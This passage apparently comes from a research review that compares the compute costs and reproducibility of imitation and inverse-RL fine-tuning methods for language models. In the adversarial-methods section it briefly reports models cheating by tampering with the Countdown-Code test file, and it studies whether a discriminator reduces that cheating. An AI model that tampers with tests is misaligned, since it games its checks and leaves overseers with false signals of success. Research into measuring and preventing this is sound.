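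The online methods use much more compute, which their results need to justify. On WMT22, online IQLearn scored no higher than the offline version, and its clearest benefit was more varied answers on GSM8K. Running the sampling on separate machines would shorten training time but wouldn't reduce total compute. GAIL also needs more memory, because it trains separate networks for the policy, the discriminator and the value estimates, each starting as a copy of the language model. GAIL's ratios exclude the SFT run that produces its starting checkpoint.

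Li and colleagues estimate that IRFT takes as long as one SFT run plus the time to generate answers to all the prompts. RFT takes as long as two SFT runs plus generation, about the same as RLHF, if the reward model is as large as the language model. If generation were as slow relative to training as it was on T5-base, one pass over the data would take 3.3 times as long with IRFT as with SFT, and 4.3 times as long with RFT.

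The compute estimate for IRFT is probably too low. Each training pair contains two answers, and the loss also needs the reference model's probabilities for both. If computing those probabilities takes a third as much compute as a training step, training on the pairs takes about 2.7 times as much compute as SFT on the demonstrations alone. Generation brings the total to about 5 times the compute of SFT. Li and colleagues also state that IRFT needs no more memory than SFT, which is true only if the developer computes the reference probabilities in advance.

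The adversarial reasoning systems sample 8 or 16 responses per prompt, each with written reasoning. RLVR uses the same amount of compute for sampling, so the extra compute in adversarial training goes to the discriminator. In the best Countdown-Code run by Bou and colleagues, the discriminator had 32 billion parameters and the trained model had 1.7 billion, so each token took about 19 times as much compute to process in the discriminator. The discriminator processes only the prompt and the final answer, which offsets part of the difference, and the developer can discard it after training.

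RAL also needed more training steps than RLVR on two of its three tasks with checkable answers. On multiplication, the discriminators with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters came close to RLVR's accuracy after 2,000 steps and caught up by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the largest discriminator needed about 4,000 steps to pull ahead. RAL matched RLVR's final accuracy on these two tasks but not its accuracy at equal compute. On the third task, molecular formulas, RAL improved faster than RLVR. The slower training matters less when no verifier exists, because RLVR can't be used then.

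### Spending the same budget on SFT

The simplest use of a larger compute budget is to tune SFT better. On T5-base, one GAIL run takes somewhat longer than four complete SFT runs, each with a different learning rate.

More epochs of SFT are often a poor use of extra compute. In the Self-Rewarding PPO experiments, training Mistral-7B with SFT for six epochs instead of two lowered its average score. Bou and colleagues trained their SFT baselines until the baselines stopped improving, so more epochs would not have helped there either. SFT did badly on multiplication and Countdown-Code, where it probably needed written reasoning in the training data. A developer could have used the extra compute to generate that reasoning.

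Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is one way to produce such reasoning. On T5-base, sampling a batch and making one SFT update takes 632 milliseconds, while an online IQLearn step takes 639. Rejection sampling is therefore a natural control for online IRL on any task where a program can compare the sampled answer with the demonstrated one. It would work poorly for T5-base on GSM8K, because the model solves so few problems that nearly all its samples would be thrown away.

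The developer could also train with SFT and use the compute saved to sample several answers to each question and choose the best. On T5-base, an SFT update takes 705 milliseconds less than a GAIL update, enough time to sample about 51 answers. Sampling four answers per question instead of one means three extra answers, so the time saved per update covers 17 questions. The saving from 10,000 updates would cover 170,000 questions, not counting the compute needed to choose among the answers. That is plenty for a research model. For a widely used product, GAIL could soon require less compute overall, provided that its single answers were as good as the best of four from SFT.

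### A comparison with the budgets counted

Chaudhry compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO and carefully tracked the resources each method used. The study is a good model for testing whether an inferred reward is worth the resources it requires, but its results can't answer that question because it doesn't test IRL and both methods rely on a verifier.

Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses on 7 September 2026 and the predictions on 12 September, and training began the next day. Chaudhry also recorded which results would refute each hypothesis. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with both methods, using three seeds on each of three prompt sets: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 problems in the mixed set that the starting model solved in some but not all of its eight attempts. Each pair in the table lists the figure for rejection-sampling fine-tuning first, then the figure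 for GRPO.

| Prompt set | Sampled solutions | Training tokens (millions) | GRPO's lead on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19,200 / 19,200 | 47.2 / 12.4 | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 19,200 / 19,200 | 15.9 / 23.0 | 9.2 points |
| Sometimes solved | 14,016 / 19,200 | 13.4 / 20.6 | 10.9 points |

On the easy problems, rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the same number of samples as GRPO and trained on nearly four times as many tokens, but scored 8.4 points lower. It also had nine tuning runs per prompt set, while GRPO had none, so a shortage of compute or tuning can't explain GRPO's lead on those problems.

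The main comparison, on the 73 problems, was planned in advance, but it gave GRPO more samples even though the recorded plan called for equal sampling budgets. The other two comparisons had equal budgets, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. The lead is similar in all three, so the extra samples are unlikely to explain the main result. A repeat should still plan its comparisons in advance and keep the sampling budgets equal.

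Chaudhry predicted in writing that restricting rejection-sampling fine-tuning to the 73 problems would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with training on the full mixed set. Because the prediction was recorded, readers can see that this result counts against the original explanation.

The log of changes also shows how easily a baseline can go wrong. In the first tuning runs, the code did not train the model to produce the token that ends an answer, and 36% of the model's validation answers hit the length limit. Chaudhry fixed this and restarted the runs. A researcher who ran the baseline only once, to beat it, might have reported the bad score.

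Chaudhry also found that testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. That is more than the gain of about 1.5 points that IRFT and SPIN achieved on Zephyr, though those results average over six tasks and should vary less. Small differences between scores from different papers may therefore have nothing to do with the training method.

In a final experiment, Chaudhry tested whether GRPO benefits from sampling the model as it improves. He repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning for three rounds, each time sampling from the latest model, and this recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, higher learning rate, larger number of samples or much more frequent sampling; the experiment did not separate these effects.

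The baseline could also have been stronger. Its training set included every correct solution, so easy problems dominated. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions for the mixed set came from hard problems. The baseline hardly improved on the starting model on the test problems when the most likely token was chosen at every step. Chaudhry cites two 2025 studies in which filtered fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO when the training solutions were sampled from the current model at every iteration. An SFT control for an online IRL method should therefore sample from the current model as often as the IRL method does.

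The whole study took 252.7 GPU-hours, or about ten and a half days on a single GPU. A small group could run a similar experiment with offline IQLearn, which needs no sampling during training.

### Reruns by other groups

A gain is much less likely to come from luck or hidden tuning if another group reproduces it with its own code. But most of the available reruns are baselines in papers that propose a competing method. Researchers often tune their own method but keep the older one at its original settings, even on new data. A low score for the older method is therefore hard to interpret, but a high score is more convincing because the researchers had no reason to favor it.

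The table compares original results with reruns in three papers, all of which link to their code.

| Method and measure | Original result | Result in the rerun | Model and data in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, average leaderboard score | +5.0 points | +1.5 points (Li and colleagues) | Zephyr-7B, UltraChat |
| GEM, variety | Token entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.76 | Self-BLEU fell from 44.5 to 25.9 (Klypa and Cherednichenko) | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca |
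| GEM, pass@16 on GSM8K | +2.3 points | −3.6 to −6.0 points (Klypa and Cherednichenko) | Three maths models, 100,000 worked solutions |
| λ-PR, stories | More variety at equal precision on Olmo-1B | More variety, but quality fell from 4.6 to 2.8 out of 5 (Klypa and Cherednichenko) | Average of six models, Alpaca |
| VARL's combined reward, accuracy | About the same as with the verifier alone | −1.3, −0.4 and +9.7 points against the verifier alone (Bou and colleagues) | Qwen3 models, three tasks |
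| Discriminator alone, Countdown-Code | Little improvement | 71.8% to 87.8% correct, against 44.9% for SFT (Bou and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B |

#### SPIN

When Li and colleagues used SPIN to train the same model on the same dataset, they got less than a third of the gain originally reported. Their own method includes SPIN as a special case, so they were not trying to discredit it. Differences in the evaluation code or the number of rounds may explain part of the gap.

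Other groups' results are mixed. SPIN raised the average score of a Mistral model by 0.3 points in the AIHF paper and lowered it by 1.2 in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. It lowered Mistral-7B's average by 1.7 in the Self-Rewarding PPO experiments. In the Monash researchers' experiments, GPT-4o preferred SPIN's answers to SFT's in all 12 comparisons. The five tests aren't all independent, because Siliang Zeng co-wrote three of the papers, including the one on IRFT.

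All of these papers were promoting other methods, so SPIN may have had less tuning than it needed. Still, a developer is unlikely to get the original five-point gain. SPIN seems more likely to improve a judge's ratings of its answers than to reliably raise benchmark scores.

#### GEM and λ-PR

GEM's effect on variety replicated well. Klypa and Cherednichenko used the same Llama model as the original GEM paper but different training data, and they trained small adapters on a compressed copy of the model. Self-BLEU on short prompts, which is lower when outputs are more varied, fell by 18.6 points, while judged quality fell only from 4.2 to 4.1. Variety also exceeded SFT's on the other five models. They used GEM's original settings without further tuning, which makes the result more convincing.

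The claim that this variety helps solve more problems did not hold up as well. Across the three maths models and three tests, GEM's pass@16 was higher than SFT's in four cases, lower in four and equal in one, and averaged 0.9 points lower. This shows that greater variety in ordinary writing need not carry over to maths. It doesn't refute the original gain, because GEM's lower sampling temperature could have reduced its chance of finding a correct answer in 16 tries.

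Klypa and Cherednichenko used the published settings for λ-PR, found the answers too poor to use and dropped the method from most later tests. It is hard to tell whether the method or its settings failed. The original experiments had already shown large losses of precision on some larger models, but the loss has an adjustable balance between precision and variety, and a search over that setting might have produced a usable model.

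#### Adversarial methods

The adversarial reasoning papers refer to one another more often than they rerun one another's methods. The RAL and VARL papers both discuss RARO, but neither reruns RARO in its main experiments. Bou and colleagues did test a reward like VARL's, which multiplies the discriminator's score by the verifier's verdict.

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, this combined reward gave about the same accuracy as the verifier alone, which supports VARL's claim that the discriminator does not reduce accuracy. On molecular formulas, it gave accuracy 9.7 points higher than the verifier alone. RAL with larger discriminators scored higher than the combined reward on all three tasks, but the combined reward was tested only with a discriminator the size of the trained model. With a discriminator of that size, RAL scored 77.3% on molecular formulas and the combined reward 77.6%,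 although RAL trained for longer.

The rerun did not test VARL's main benefits, a more human style and less cheating. Bou and colleagues saw little tampering with the test file in Countdown-Code. They point out that the model in the VARL experiment had first been trained on demonstrations that included cheating. Because they saw so little cheating, their results can't show whether the discriminator prevents it.

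The two papers report different results from training on a discriminator's reward alone. In *Right in the Right Way*, this did little for accuracy on Countdown-Code. Bou and colleagues reached 71.8% on their version of the task with a 1.7-billion-parameter discriminator, smaller than the 3-billion-parameter one in the VARL experiment, so discriminator size can't explain the difference.

Several other differences could explain the different results. Bou and colleagues started with a model that could already reason, put the rules of the game in the discriminator's prompt and trained for thousands of steps. The VARL experiment started with an older model, and its demonstrations included cheating. Running RAL from the VARL starting checkpoint, with and without the rules in the discriminator's prompt, would narrow down the cause. RARO's strong result on ordinary Countdown makes it more plausible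 that a discriminator can replace a verifier on this kind of task, but RARO also used different models and demonstrations.

The 2021 TextGAIL paper applied GAIL to language models and reported an improvement over SFT. Wulfmeier and colleagues had more trouble when they applied GAIL to T5. A model can end its answer at any point, so if the discriminator gives negative rewards, the model can learn to stop at once. With positive rewards and no added SFT loss, the model often kept writing until the length limit, and its summaries got worse. Another group could easily get a different result from the same algorithm by changing the scale of the reward.

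#### Offline IQLearn

The closest outside support for offline IQLearn comes from SequenceMatch, an earlier method from a different group that also scored higher than SFT on translation and maths. This support is weak because most of SequenceMatch's error margins overlapped with SFT's, and because, unlike offline IQLearn, it trains the model on its own samples and lets it delete tokens.

Repeating the PaLM 2 experiments exactly would be difficult, since Google has not released the model's weights and the paper links to no code. The T5 experiments are much easier to repeat because the models and datasets are public, the paper lists the learning rate and batch sizes, and the penalty takes only a few lines to add to an SFT program. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found that they could leave out two refinements from earlier work, extra KL regularization and learned values for the end of the text,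 so another group would have fewer settings to get right.
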